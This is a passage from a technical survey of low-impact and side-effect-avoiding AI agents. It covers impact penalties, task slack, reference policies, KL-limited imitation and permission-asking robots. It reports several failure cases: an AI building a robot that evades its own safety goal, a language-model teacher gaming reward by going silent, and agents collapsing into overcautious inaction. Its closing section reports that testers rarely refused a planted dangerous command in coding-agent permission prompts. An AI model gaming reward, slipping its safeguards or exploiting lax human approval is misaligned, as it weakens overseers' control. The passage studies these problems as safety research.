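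The article considers exempting only the typical consequences of a task, a criterion that might not need such information. Most ways of painting a car pink lead people to notice, while very few lead to replicating machines. But people sometimes want less than the typical effect. An agent that shuts down a nuclear power plant should try to prevent any release of radioactivity, not aim for the usual amount.

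Whether the causal test would catch the nanomachines depends on how the designers describe the goal. If the agent's model sets only the car's colour, that model contains no nanomachines, so their spread counts as a side effect. If the model sets "this paint is on the car", the spread follows from the goal and is exempt. Describing only the colour also makes the smell of ordinary paint a side effect, so an agent that has never smelled fresh paint might refuse to paint the car at all.

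Designers can also name the consequences they want. For example, they can specify that curing cancer may make people feel healthier and leave more people alive and using resources, and the agent can then keep its other effects small. *Low impact* suggests that an agent with limited tasks might need only a few such permissions. This amounts to extending the allow list by hand, and it works as long as the designers can foresee the effects of success.

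### One large effect, chosen in advance

People can often describe the good they want more exactly than the harms they fear. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use this to let an otherwise cautious AI have one large effect. (Armstrong also devised the example of the bucket and the pool.) Their AI maximises

> U = u − μR

where u is the value of the task, R measures the AI's impact, and μ does the job of the penalty weight λ. The impact is the difference between the world with the AI and a world in which nobody ever managed to turn it on. They put an upper limit on u so that the AI can't justify a huge impact with a huge success.

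They first consider starting with a μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI does something useful, but they don't think this is safe. The designers might lower μ a million times without any result, and the next step might take the AI straight from inaction to dangerous behaviour. For some tasks there may be no safe value, because people would report and discuss the fact that the AI had done anything, and this could influence economic policy or the future of AI research. The AI would then have to choose between inaction and a large impact.

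Armstrong and Levinstein therefore exempt a chosen effect, such as a message O from the AI. Let X mean that the AI is on and ¬X that it is off. For each possible world w, V_w lists the values of millions or billions of varied features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty is

> R = max over w of |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|

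When the AI is off, a separate system sends a random message, which might be the same message O that the AI sends when it is on. The penalty compares the world where the AI sends O with the world where the random system happens to send O. If the AI also takes over a factory, the worlds differ and the penalty rises. But the penalty doesn't count any harm that the message itself does, because the message is the same in both worlds. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the message can still be very dangerous. In the blog post *High impact from low impact*, Armstrong admits that a special output channel "feels like cheating".

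Another version exempts a result instead of a message. Suppose people want the AI to make them rich with stock market advice. If their fortune has grown tenfold after a year, they announce that the advice was good. The penalty then compares two worlds in which they make this announcement, one where they followed the AI's advice and one where they got lucky with random advice. The AI is free to make them rich, but the rest of the world should look as it would if they had become rich by luck.

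This comparison handles follow-on effects better than the causal test does. If a car turned pink without the AI's help, somebody almost certainly used ordinary paint, so the smell of paint is exempt but replicating nanomachines are not. However, the comparison only works if the result could plausibly have happened without the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein want the probability of that not to be too low, and give the example of picking the best of a thousand stocks, which a random choice would do one time in a thousand. The chance of someone stumbling on a general cure for cancer is lower than that, so the comparison gives little guidance on what the world should look like after the AI finds one.

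The last design in "Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" divides a large effect between two AIs. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser can deflect it if given the right coordinates. Alice works out the horizontal coordinate and Bob the vertical one. Each AI is designed to consider only worlds in which the other is off. The laser would miss in those worlds regardless of the AI's output, so supplying a correct coordinate has little impact there. Both AIs are in fact on, so the laser receives both correct coordinates and hits the asteroid.

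The design fails if the AIs can move around and see each other, because each would have to act as if the other were off while observing that it was on. In *High impact from low impact continued*, Armstrong describes a more serious flaw. Alice could build a robot that supplies the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else if Bob is on. Since Alice cares only about worlds where Bob is off, her goal does nothing to make the robot safe in the actual world, where he is on. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), added that even a correct coordinate could be dangerous if the AI worked out the physics for itself, because it might find an unintended way for the number to affect the world.

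These designs help most when the task requires one known effect that would otherwise be forbidden. In the two-path example, the user would need to choose between the carpet and the boxes, or whatever the unknown features are, before the robot set off. A user who could make that choice could have put those features on the allow list instead.

### Putting the task first

Saisubramanian and colleagues approach the problem from the other end in their 2022 paper. Their agent protects its task and avoids side effects only as far as the task allows. It works with two objectives in a fixed order. It first finds the highest expected reward it could earn from the task, V*, and then solves this problem:

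> Minimise the expected side-effect penalty, among policies whose expected task reward is at least V* − δ

The slack δ is the amount of task reward the user will give up to avoid side effects. To stay within it, the agent rules out any action that would lose more than (1 − γ)δ compared with the best available action in that state. With γ = 0.95 and δ = 10, it may give up 0.5 at each step. If it gave up that much at every step forever, the discounted total would be 0.5/0.05 = 10.

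The earlier vase example shows how this prevents collapse. Delivering the box by the straight route earns 10 points, the detour earns 9, and doing nothing earns 0. With a slack of 3, the robot considers only policies worth at least 7, and takes the detour because it does no damage. If a cupboard blocks the detour, the robot takes the straight route and breaks the vase. It can't choose inaction, because 0 is below 7. This holds no matter how many novel effects the straight route has or how high the penalty for each is.

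The guarantee holds only if the slack is smaller than the difference between doing the task and doing nothing. A slack of 10 or more would permit inaction again, and inaction would have the lowest penalty whenever every way of doing the task did some damage.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also give a way to calculate the smallest slack that lets the agent avoid all negative side effects. Their method solves the task once normally and once without any action that has such an effect. The slack is the difference in expected reward between the two solutions, which is 1 point in the room with the open detour. If the second problem has no solution, the method returns infinity, and the user has to choose a slack.

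A user may choose a small slack even when a harmless route exists. If the robot would take ten times longer to push the box around a rug, she may prefer to let the rug get a little dirty. The agent also gives up as much task reward as the slack allows, even to reduce side effects only slightly. In one example, a slack of a quarter of the best task reward leaves an expected penalty of only 3. Removing that penalty takes twice as much slack, which many users would not think worthwhile.

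This gives up the ability to refuse a task that would do too much damage. Suppose a fast route earns 10 points and does some damage, while a slow route earns 6 and does none. With a slack of 3, the robot must take the fast route, whether the penalty for the damage is 5 or 5,000. An agent that subtracted a penalty of 5 from its reward would score 5 on the fast route and choose the slow one.

Saisubramanian and colleagues accept this because they designed their method for effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical, and that never prevent the agent from finishing its task. They object that Zhang and colleagues' agent stops working when side effects are unavoidable, which makes it unsuitable when the user expects the task to be finished with as little damage as possible. The objection is fair for a robot that might dirty a rug, but under default-deny the agent faces effects that nobody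 has judged, so it may not know whether they are that minor or far more serious.

A designer could keep a hard ban on changing locked features and put the task first only when the remaining effects are unknown. The robot would never cause an effect that the user had prohibited, and it would avoid novel effects when doing so gave up little reward. If every route had a novel effect, the robot would still take the risk. In the two-path example, both paths have two novel effects, so the robot would choose the path with the higher reward, with the same 30% chance of success as under the best-plan exemption.

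Sometimes a person can remove the conflict by changing the surroundings. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this environment shaping, and mention that Amazon covered skylights in its warehouses to reduce glare for its robots. Similarly, if a user rolls up the rug before the robot starts, the robot can do its task without the side effect. But she has to know beforehand which effect to prevent, so this helps more with familiar damage than with novel effects.

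### Tasks that work through side effects

All these exemptions assume that the agent can separate its task from everything else it changes. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, questioned this in the discussion of Turner's allow list, because some tasks necessarily have many side effects. An agent that has to make money will change what people own and how they feel. Making customers happy is usually good, but some ways of doing it are bad. The agent is allowed to exploit some quirks of the stock market but not to hack a bank.

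Dai's other example was winning a war. The agent should spare civilians, but not value their lives so highly that an enemy using human shields becomes unbeatable. He argued that the agent needs a detailed model of the user's values to choose well among effects like these. If it has one, it can use the same model for simple tasks and doesn't need a separate method for avoiding side effects.

Turner replied that the aim was to reduce impact while solving any given problem. He also thought Dai was assuming an agent that already shared human values. Designers may not know whether their agent does, so they might add an impact measure for the same reason they would add an off switch. Extreme ways of pursuing a goal often have very large side effects, and a good measure would limit the damage from an agent with the wrong values. Turner said his allow list was not yet good enough for this.

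Krakovna made a similar case on AXRP, describing work on side effects as a minimal form of value alignment. Human values are complicated, but a general rule such as keeping impact low might be easier to specify and could still prevent catastrophes.

Turner's reply explains why a separate safeguard could be useful, but it doesn't answer the argument that default-deny collapses into inaction. A safeguard that forbids every novel effect would stop a well-meaning agent from starting a business as surely as it would stop a dangerous agent.

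Jessica Taylor, one of the researchers behind the house example, gave a more detailed answer. She imagined an agent whose model of the world people could translate into familiar terms. For a task like making money, the agent would list the main effects besides the money, such as the sale of a product and other people having less to spend. It would score those effects, then check that the list explained any further consequences of the plan. Winning a war seemed too hard to define, so she would give the agent specific military objectives instead.

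Dai doubted that anyone could write the scoring rule. People want the agent to make money by inventing and selling useful gadgets, but not by running a Ponzi scheme, selling a biological weapon design to a terrorist or selling gadgets that may catch fire. He didn't see how a rule could separate the acceptable ways from the unacceptable ones without being a complete account of what the user values.

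Taylor answered that the rule could be more cautious than such an account. People may not want an agent to cause either an outcome or its opposite. For example, they might object to an agent deciding an election for either candidate. An ordinary ranking of outcomes can't express this, because it only orders results from better to worse. She acknowledged that her proposal left most of the difficulty to translating between the agent's model and human concepts. She also didn't know how to classify some effects on people, such as a passer-by seeing a robot build a house.

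Taylor's rule would only have to reject bad plans, which takes less information than ranking every possible plan. But it would still have to distinguish a Ponzi scheme from an honest investment fund, and it couldn't do that from the size or novelty of their effects alone, so Dai's objection stands on this point. A task-relevance exemption can allow the agent to sell something to make money, but it doesn't determine which things the agent may sell.

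In the discussion below *Low impact*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested that the agent could learn to predict which changes people would call problematic. Its model of their values could be crude at first. An agent that recognized big changes but not important ones might learn that 1% of big changes are important, and treat every big change suitably cautiously. The article's author replied that any check strong enough to catch disasters would also raise a huge number of false alarms, because the agent would lack the knowledge to tell disasters from harmless changes. If the agent had to avoid every change that raised an alarm, it would again do nothing.

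## Replacing inaction with a reference policy

An agent that rejects any action that might cause a disaster needs a fallback. In most designs so far, the fallback is to do nothing. Designers could instead give the agent a reference policy, a way of acting that people already accept as safe. For example, a new delivery robot could follow the route that the old one drove every day for five years.

Designers can judge effects against the reference policy, so that the agent rejects a plan only if it might be worse than the reference. They can also use the reference as a fallback, so that the agent does what the reference would do whenever it is unsure. Some methods do both.

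### Worst-case gain over the reference

Suppose the agent doesn't know how much the user cares about various features of the world. As in Lavaland, φ(π) lists the feature counts of a policy π, and w is one of the sets of weights that the agent considers possible. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case gain over the reference:

> worst-case gain of π = min over possible w of w·(φ(π) − φ(reference))

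*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) used a gain of this kind for an agent that is unsure how the world behaves, whereas the agent here is unsure what the user wants.

Say a robot comes to an unfamiliar type of floor. For the user, crossing a tile could be worth anything from −10 points, if the wheels scratch it, to +2, if they polish it. The robot has a plan that earns 5 points and crosses three tiles.

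| Standard of comparison | Worst-case gain of the plan | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 5 − 3 × 10 = −25 | Stays put |
| Reference that earns 4 and crosses 3 tiles | 5 − 4 = 1 | Follows its plan |
| Reference that earns 4 and crosses 2 tiles | 1 − 10 = −9 | Follows the reference |
| Reference that earns 4 and crosses 4 tiles | 1 − 2 = −1 | Follows the reference |

When the plan and the reference cross the same number of tiles, the value of the floor cancels out and the robot takes the plan that earns more. When the plan crosses one more tile, the robot follows the reference and still does the task. In the last row, the plan crosses fewer unfamiliar tiles than the reference, yet the robot rejects it because the user might like having the floor polished. The rule favours whatever the reference does, even if another option would disturb less.

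The robot can always follow the reference, which gives a gain of 0, so the best worst-case gain is never negative. This means the user is never worse off than she would be under the reference, as long as her real weights are among those the robot considers. The robot would do nothing only if doing nothing were at least as good as the reference under every set of weights. Suppose it learned that the user loses between 5 and 10 points for each tile. Staying put would then beat the two-tile reference by at least 2 × 5 − 4 = 6 points, so the robot would be right not to follow the reference.

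The cancellation works only if the plan and the reference involve the same unknown. If the plan crosses three tiles of unfamiliar marble and the reference crosses three of unfamiliar cork, the marble could be worth −10 a tile and the cork +2. The worst-case gain is then 1 − 30 − 6 = −35, which is lower than the plan's score when compared with doing nothing. A designer could make the marble and cork cancel by counting both as "unfamiliar floor", but this would hide any real difference between them, as coarse descriptions did with the buckets of water.

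The robot doesn't have to plan for the very worst weights. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) balances the average result against the average over a chosen share of the worst cases. Suppose a plan gains 1 point over the reference but has a 1% chance of losing the user 10 points. Its worst case is −9, its average is 0.9, and its average over the worst 10% of cases is 0. A robot that weighs the last two figures equally gives the plan a score of 0.45, which is above the reference's 0, so it goes ahead.

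*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) applies this kind of balance to gains over a human demonstrator. Using the demonstrator as the standard makes it riskier for the agent to enter places the demonstrator never visited. Novelty therefore still counts against a plan, but the agent can always fall back on the demonstrator's way of doing the task.

### Copying the reference where data are thin

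Petrik and colleagues showed that maximising the worst-case gain is NP-hard for their problem, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) replaced the calculation with a simple rule. The agent learns from a fixed set of records collected by running the reference policy, which they call the baseline. It counts how often each action appears in each situation. If the count is below a threshold, the agent takes that action as often as the baseline did in that situation, and it chooses freely among the other actions.

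For example, suppose the baseline turns left 50% of the time at some junction, goes straight 30% and turns right 20%. The records contain many cases of turning left and going straight, but hardly any right turns. The agent still turns right 20% of the time, and the other 80% of the time it takes whichever of the two familiar actions looks better.

Laroche and colleagues proved an upper bound on how much worse the resulting policy can be than the baseline. The bound holds with high probability, and quadrupling the threshold halves its main term. The proof assumes that the number of situations is finite and that the baseline itself collected the records.

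The guarantee is very loose in practice. The experiments used a grid of 25 squares, where the best policy scores 0.6, and one of the thresholds tested was 20 records. With those numbers, the formula allows the agent to fall short of the baseline by more than 100, so it guarantees nothing. The evidence for safety at that threshold comes from the experiments.

In those experiments, the agent had to cross the grid from one corner to the opposite corner. It moved in the intended direction 75% of the time and otherwise slipped. The baseline scored 0.4. Laroche and colleagues generated new records and trained a policy on them 100,000 times.

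Under ordinary worst-case planning, the agent stayed in the centre of the grid, where it had the most data, and ignored the goal. Another method subtracted a penalty for actions that were rare in the records. At a penalty setting of 0.004 or more, the agent behaved in much the same way, and at 0.002 or less it was as reckless as an agent with no penalty. At 0.003 it did very well on average, although some of its runs on small data sets were catastrophic. This penalty is closer to a penalty on novelty than anything in SafeLife, and its useful range was very narrow.

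Baseline bootstrapping improved on the baseline, and even the average of its worst 1% of runs was no lower than the baseline, except when the threshold was low and only ten journeys had been recorded. The agent copied a policy that reached the goal, so it had no reason to wait in the middle.

How much the method helps depends on the baseline. In randomly generated worlds with a very good baseline, it was the only approach whose worst runs remained safe. With a poor baseline and little data, it was too conservative, and an agent that simply trusted the data did better. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) later replaced the threshold with a sliding scale, so that the less certain the agent is about an action, the less it may depart from the baseline. This let the agent take more risks while still having a provable safety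 guarantee.

### Relative pessimism

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, return to the worst-case gain in offline reinforcement learning, which trains an agent only on recorded experience. They call it absolute pessimism when the agent maximises its worst-case reward, and relative pessimism when it maximises its worst-case advantage over the policy that produced the records.

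The method trains two programs, an actor and a critic, against each other. The actor proposes a policy. The critic looks for an estimate of the policy's value that makes the policy look as bad as possible compared with the recorded behaviour, while staying roughly consistent with the records. A setting β controls the weight of that consistency in the critic's objective.

If the actor proposes the recorded behaviour, the critic can't make it look worse than itself, so its worst-case advantage is exactly 0. The best policy the actor can find therefore does at least as well as the recorded one, whatever the value of β. Under absolute pessimism, this guarantee holds only if the designer chooses β well, which is hard to check with only old records. In one simulated task, the relative version beat the recorded behaviour for values of β from 0.01 to 10, while the absolute version did so only in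 a narrow range.

The proof mainly assumes that the critic can represent the true value of each policy and that the actor can represent the recorded behaviour. Limited data also introduces an error, which shrinks as the amount of data grows.

The second condition seems to have failed when the records came from people. On one set of records from a simulated walker, the method raised the score from 14.8 to 92.5. But on recordings of people doing a hammering task, the people scored 25.4 and the trained agent scored 1.5. None of the competing methods improved on the people either. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the actor could not represent what the people did. This is a serious weakness if designers hope to use careful human behaviour as the reference.

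Some designers want a reference that differs from the policy behind their records. *ARMOR* (2022) introduces a method for this case. It keeps every model of the world that fits the records nearly as well as the best one, then chooses

> the policy with the highest value of min over those models of (reward of the policy − reward of the reference)

The reference can be any policy, even one that visits places missing from the records. Its gain over itself is 0 in every model, so the agent can always return to it. The guarantee requires the true model to be among those the method considers. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that the guarantee can also fail when the search is too weak to find the worst model, because the agent may then wrongly conclude that its new policy is safe.

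### An agent that hands over to a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that falls back on a mentor. The mentor can be a person or a policy known to be safe.

The agent assigns a probability to each of its world models. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold β, such as 95%, and finds the policy whose worst-case expected reward across these models is highest. Before acting, it samples a world model and a mentor model according to its beliefs and calculates the reward the mentor would get. If that exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, the mentor acts instead. The mentor also acts whenever the agent's worst-case reward is zero.

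Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, although the mentor might. The designers don't have to list such events or even recognise them. To prove this, Cohen and Hutter take an event, such as driving over a carpet, and imagine a world identical to the real one until the event occurs, after which every reward is zero. As long as nobody has driven over a carpet, the agent's experience fits both worlds equally well. If β is high enough, the agent considers the imagined world when it works out the worst case, so driving over a carpet looks worthless.

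Here, worst-case planning produces something very like a ban on novel effects, but it doesn't lead to the same collapse into inaction. When every action might end the rewards, the default-deny robot stands still, while this agent calls its mentor. If the mentor drives over the carpet and the rewards continue, the agent can discard the imaginary world and may later cross the carpet itself.

The required pessimism can be extreme. The probability that the agent breaks a precedent is at most

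> (1 − β) / p

where p is the agent's initial belief in the imaginary world. If p is one in a million, β must be at least 99.999999% to bring that probability down to 1%. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act alone for a long time at the start, which would make the agent much surer of the real world and raise p in effect.

Agents usually assign lower initial probability to more complicated models, so p tends to be smaller for events that take longer to describe, and no single value of β covers every event. This limit is desirable because everything the agent does is unprecedented if described in enough detail, so an agent that avoided every unprecedented event could only call its mentor.

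In the long run, the agent earns at least as much as the mentor would, and the chance that it calls the mentor falls towards zero. It can outperform the mentor by making better use of familiar actions. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads earns 1 point and tails only half a point. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

These results hold only in the limit, with no guarantee of how soon the agent gets there. Cohen and Hutter also assume that the true world and the true mentor are among the agent's models. Their agent takes too much computation to run except with very simple sets of models.

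### What a reference doesn't settle

The guarantees compare the agent with its reference, so they don't limit the harm the reference itself does. If the unfamiliar floor is actually worth −10 a tile, the two-tile reference earns 4 points and does 20 points of damage. A robot that follows the reference has a gain of 0, but it leaves the user 16 points worse off than if it had stayed in its corner. A company might accept its old robot's route as the reference only because nobody has checked the floor for damage.

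A policy can also do more of a harm that nobody recorded, because the methods of Laroche and colleagues and of Cheng and colleagues compare recorded rewards. Suppose the baseline sometimes takes a short cut across a carpet, often enough to provide plenty of data, and the reward ignores dirt. The new policy may take the short cut every time, earning more reward than the baseline, as the methods promise, but ruining the carpet.

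People accept a reference policy in the places where they have seen it work. In a new building, a robot that delivers parcels in the familiar way may dirty a carpet, an effect nobody has approved, so the second premise of the collapse argument applies to the reference policy too. Designers who let the robot follow it anyway are permitting novel effects that come from an accepted policy. That is a sensible risk if the policy is to act as a careful person would, since that person would notice the carpet and walk around it, but it is harder to justify if the policy is a fixed route.

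Sometimes the reference policy doesn't specify an action. For example, a table of recorded actions has no entry for a tree across the road. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a policy known to be safe, but they warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible. For tasks that need continuous control, such as driving, they consider designing a safe reference policy an open problem.

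Even a good reference policy can hold the agent back. Cheng and colleagues can guarantee results close to those of the best policy only if the records cover the situations that the best policy would lead to. If no one has tried the back staircase, the agent has no evidence that it is quicker, so it keeps delivering parcels by the old route. This is much better than idling but may be far from the best the agent could do.

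### Staying close to a learned imitation

Designers often have only records of what a trusted person did, not the reference policy. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimated the baseline from such records and still proved guarantees relative to the true baseline. In their experiments, the agent did only slightly worse than one that knew the baseline.

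*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines a method in which one program learns to imitate a person and a second agent maximises reward while staying close to that imitation. The paper describes this as standard practice for the leading language models of the time, which learn to predict human text before reinforcement learning adjusts them.

The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

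> KL(agent‖reference) = average, when the agent acts, of log(agent's probability of its actions / reference's probability of them)

If the reference takes an action once in 100 times and the agent always takes it, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the reference never takes the action, the divergence is infinite. A limit on divergence from the trusted person would therefore rule out everything the person would never do.

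Limiting an agent's divergence from an imitation of a person does not limit its divergence from the person. Suppose the person would never open a certain valve, but the imitator has seen too little to be sure and gives it a 1% chance. Measured over the person's actions, the divergence between the person and the imitation is only about 0.01 nats. An agent that opens the valve 1% of the time matches the imitation perfectly, yet its divergence from the person is infinite. If the limit on divergence from the imitation is 4.6 nats, the agent can open the valve every time.

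Cohen and colleagues proved that new situations make this problem general. Their ideal imitator weighs every computable account of the person's behaviour and gives more belief to simpler ones. For any account of the person, there is another that agrees with it until some unprecedented event and then switches to maximising the agent's reward, so no record from before the event can distinguish the two. If the second account takes 20 more bits to write down, the imitator gives it at least 2^−20, or about one millionth, as much belief as the first. An agent that acts on the second account has a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats, however long it goes on acting.

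Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent is cautious because it can't rule out a world in which a new event ends all reward. An imitator likewise can't rule out that the person it imitates would behave quite differently after a new event, but an agent that maximises reward can use this doubt as permission to behave differently too.

More training data hardly helps, because it rules out only the switches that would already have happened. The agent then has to wait for a somewhat more complicated new event. Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous data sets.

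They also ran a small experiment with Mixtral, a language model that had learned only to predict text. One copy played a student and another played a teacher. The teacher earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive, and had a divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half a point, and many empty exchanges fit into one conversation.

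Most of the divergence came at the start, when the teacher switched to silence. After a few empty turns, the imitation predicted more of them, so continuing added little divergence. Longer conversations had at least as large a share of empty turns as shorter ones. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student like this. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original model's teaching above that of the agent with the smaller budget 85% of the time.

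This teacher did nothing because silence earned a high reward, so the experiment isn't an example of collapse under a ban. It shows that a limit on divergence can still allow behaviour that the trusted person would avoid. The experiment only partly supports the theorem. Mixtral is not an ideal imitator, and the theory concerns behaviour that is simple because it earns a high reward, but silence was simple for other reasons. Cohen and colleagues say that both the model and its training were too weak to test the theory directly.

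They propose a more pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda designed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one model has the person turning left 90% of the time and right 10%, and another has 60% and 40%, the imitator turns left 60% of the time, turns right 10%, and asks the person for help the remaining 30%.

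If the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator assigns zero probability to any action the person would never take. An agent that stays within a given divergence of this imitator is then at least as close to the person. Nobody had a practical way to build such an imitator when Cohen and colleagues wrote, and they were reluctant to trust a handful of trained models as a substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic. They also expected the limit on divergence to hold back an agent capable of much more than the person.

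The drawback is greatest in unfamiliar situations. If one plausible model predicts that the person always turns left and another predicts that they always turn right, both actions get a probability of zero. As under default-deny, the agent then has no permitted action of its own and can only ask for help.

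## Asking for permission instead of refusing

A default-deny agent can extend its allow list by asking. If the robot in the room with the switch asks whether it may dirty the carpet and the owner says yes, the carpet becomes a free feature and the robot can set off without breaking its rule. Cohen and Hutter's agent hands control to its mentor when it is unsure, while a robot that asks permission needs only an answer and then does the work itself.

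An agent that asks for permission may need many answers. If each effect has a 1% chance of being new, a plan with 300 effects has three new ones on average, so an agent that carries out 50 such plans a day would ask its owner about 150 questions. Whether asking helps depends on how few questions the agent needs to ask and how well people answer them.

### Which features are worth asking about

In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues tried to minimize the average number of questions a robot asks. Their robot asks about one unknown feature at a time, and the user replies that the feature is free or locked. It starts with an estimate of how likely each feature is to be free, and it stops asking once it has found a safe policy or proved that none exists.

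The robot can skip asking about many unknown features. It first works out which policies could be the best safe one, depending on the user's answers. Zhang and colleagues call these dominating policies, and the unknown features they change are the relevant features. The two-path example also has a fourth unknown feature, which neither path changes. Learning whether it is free or locked wouldn't open or close a path, so the robot doesn't ask about it.

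The robot then keeps two lists. The first contains the irreducible infeasible sets, or blocking groups, which are {1} and {2, 3} in the two-path example. Once the robot knows of a free feature in every group, it has a safe path. The second list contains the unknown features each path changes, here {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Once the robot knows of a locked feature on every path, it has proved that no safe path exists.

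Both lists pose a set-cover problem, which means picking the fewest items so that every group contains at least one of them. The robot's version is harder than the textbook one because the robot can choose what to ask about but has no control over the answer.

### Choosing the next question

The robot doesn't know beforehand which list it will complete, so it scores each question by the progress it can expect on both:

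> score = P(free) × share of remaining blocking groups that contain the feature + P(locked) × share of remaining paths that change the feature

In the two-path example, feature 1 is free with probability 0.5 and features 2 and 3 with probability 0.6 each. Feature 1 is in one of the two blocking groups and on both paths, so it scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75. Features 2 and 3 each score 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5. The robot therefore asks about feature 1.

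Half the time the user says that feature 1 is locked, which closes both paths, and the robot stops after one question. Otherwise it asks about feature 2. If that is free, the upper path is safe and the robot has asked two questions. If not, it has to ask about feature 3 as well. The average is

> 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7 questions

and no other order does better.

A more obvious rule is to pick the path most likely to be safe and ask about whichever of its features is most likely to be free. A robot following this rule starts with feature 2 or feature 3 and needs 2.24 questions on average. It asks the question most likely to get a yes, but a yes about feature 2 doesn't help until the robot also knows about feature 1. The better rule considers how much the robot can learn from a no.

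Following the score can still lead the robot to ask a poor question. Suppose feature 1 has a 0.9 probability of being free, and features 2 and 3 have a 0.1 probability each. Feature 1 scores 0.55 and the others 0.5, so the robot again asks about feature 1 first, and it needs 2.71 questions on average. But a safe path exists only about 17% of the time, so the robot would do better trying to prove that none exists. Starting with feature 2 and then, if it is locked, asking about feature 3 takes 2.09 questions on average.

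Zhang and colleagues designed another rule that handles this case. For each possible question, the rule estimates how many more questions the robot would need to complete each list, taking into account how likely a safe path is. It then picks the question that leaves the smallest total. This takes a little more computation.

Neither rule guarantees the best order. Zhang and colleagues proved that the progress expected from a question never grows as other answers come in. Golovin and Krause had already proved that, under that condition, a robot that always asks the question with the most expected progress is close to optimal if it knows which list it will be able to complete. But this robot finds out which list that is only at the end.

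It could find the exact best order only for small problems. Each relevant feature may be free, locked or still unknown, so 14 of them have 3^14, or nearly 4.8 million, possible combinations.

### The question experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested the rules in a six-by-six grid with five randomly placed walls and 10, 12 or 14 carpets. The robot had to get from one corner to a switch in the opposite corner, and it wasn't told whether it was allowed to dirty any of the carpets. Unlike their 2018 grids, these weren't guaranteed to have a clear path. They ran 200 trials for each setting.

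Both rules needed nearly as few questions as the exact method, and fewer than simpler rules such as asking about the most likely path. The rule that estimates how many questions remain was slightly closer to the exact method. With 14 carpets, the exact method took about 41 seconds to choose each question, far longer than either rule.

They then varied how permissive the user was likely to be. If she would probably accept most carpets being dirty, the robot could do well by trying only to find a safe path. It could also do well by trying only to prove that there was none, if she would probably refuse. The rules that combined the two aims did well throughout. A competing rule was based on how much an answer would change the chance that a safe path exists. It nearly matched the set-cover score in the first experiment but did much worse for some kinds of user.

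In a ten-by-ten grid with 40 carpets and 20 walls, listing every dominating policy took too long, so the robot spent five seconds building partial lists and chose its question from those. It solved the linear program to decide when to stop, because the partial lists could no longer show this. Because the exact method was infeasible at this size, Zhang and colleagues compared the rules with an imaginary robot that already knew all the answers and asked only the questions it needed to justify its conclusion. The rule that estimates remaining questions again came closest.

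These results answer part of the collapse argument. Even when every route has a novel effect, a default-deny robot can still do the task by asking permission, provided the user would accept one of the routes. In the two-path example, the robot asks an average of 1.7 questions and recovers the 42% of cases that the default-deny robot wasted by not asking.

However, the experiments assume a lot about the user and the world. The robot treats its features as independent, so it learns nothing about one carpet from an answer about another. A person who has just agreed to two dirty carpets may be surprised to be asked about a third. Nothing in the grid changes unless the robot changes it. The robot also starts with a complete list of features, and the user understands every item on it and always answers correctly.

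### Permission prompts in coding agents

People already answer questions like these when they use coding agents, programs in which a language model writes and runs code on someone's computer. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes the default at the time for its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code could read files freely but asked before it changed a file or ran a command, apart from a few harmless commands such as one that displays a file's contents. This was close to default-deny, except that Claude Code asked the user where a default-deny system would have refused.

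The robot in the grid plans its whole route and asks only about features that could change the plan, while Claude Code asks about one action at a time, and most of its prompts concern routine work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the prompts. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

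At that rate, the agent interrupts its user about 33 times for each refusal. A careful user would also approve harmless commands, and Anthropic thinks most of the prompts are harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. Testing whether people notice the harmful ones requires showing them a prompt they ought to refuse.

Anthropic tested how often people refuse a dangerous command when asked to approve it. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company and told them only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, but approving it would not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

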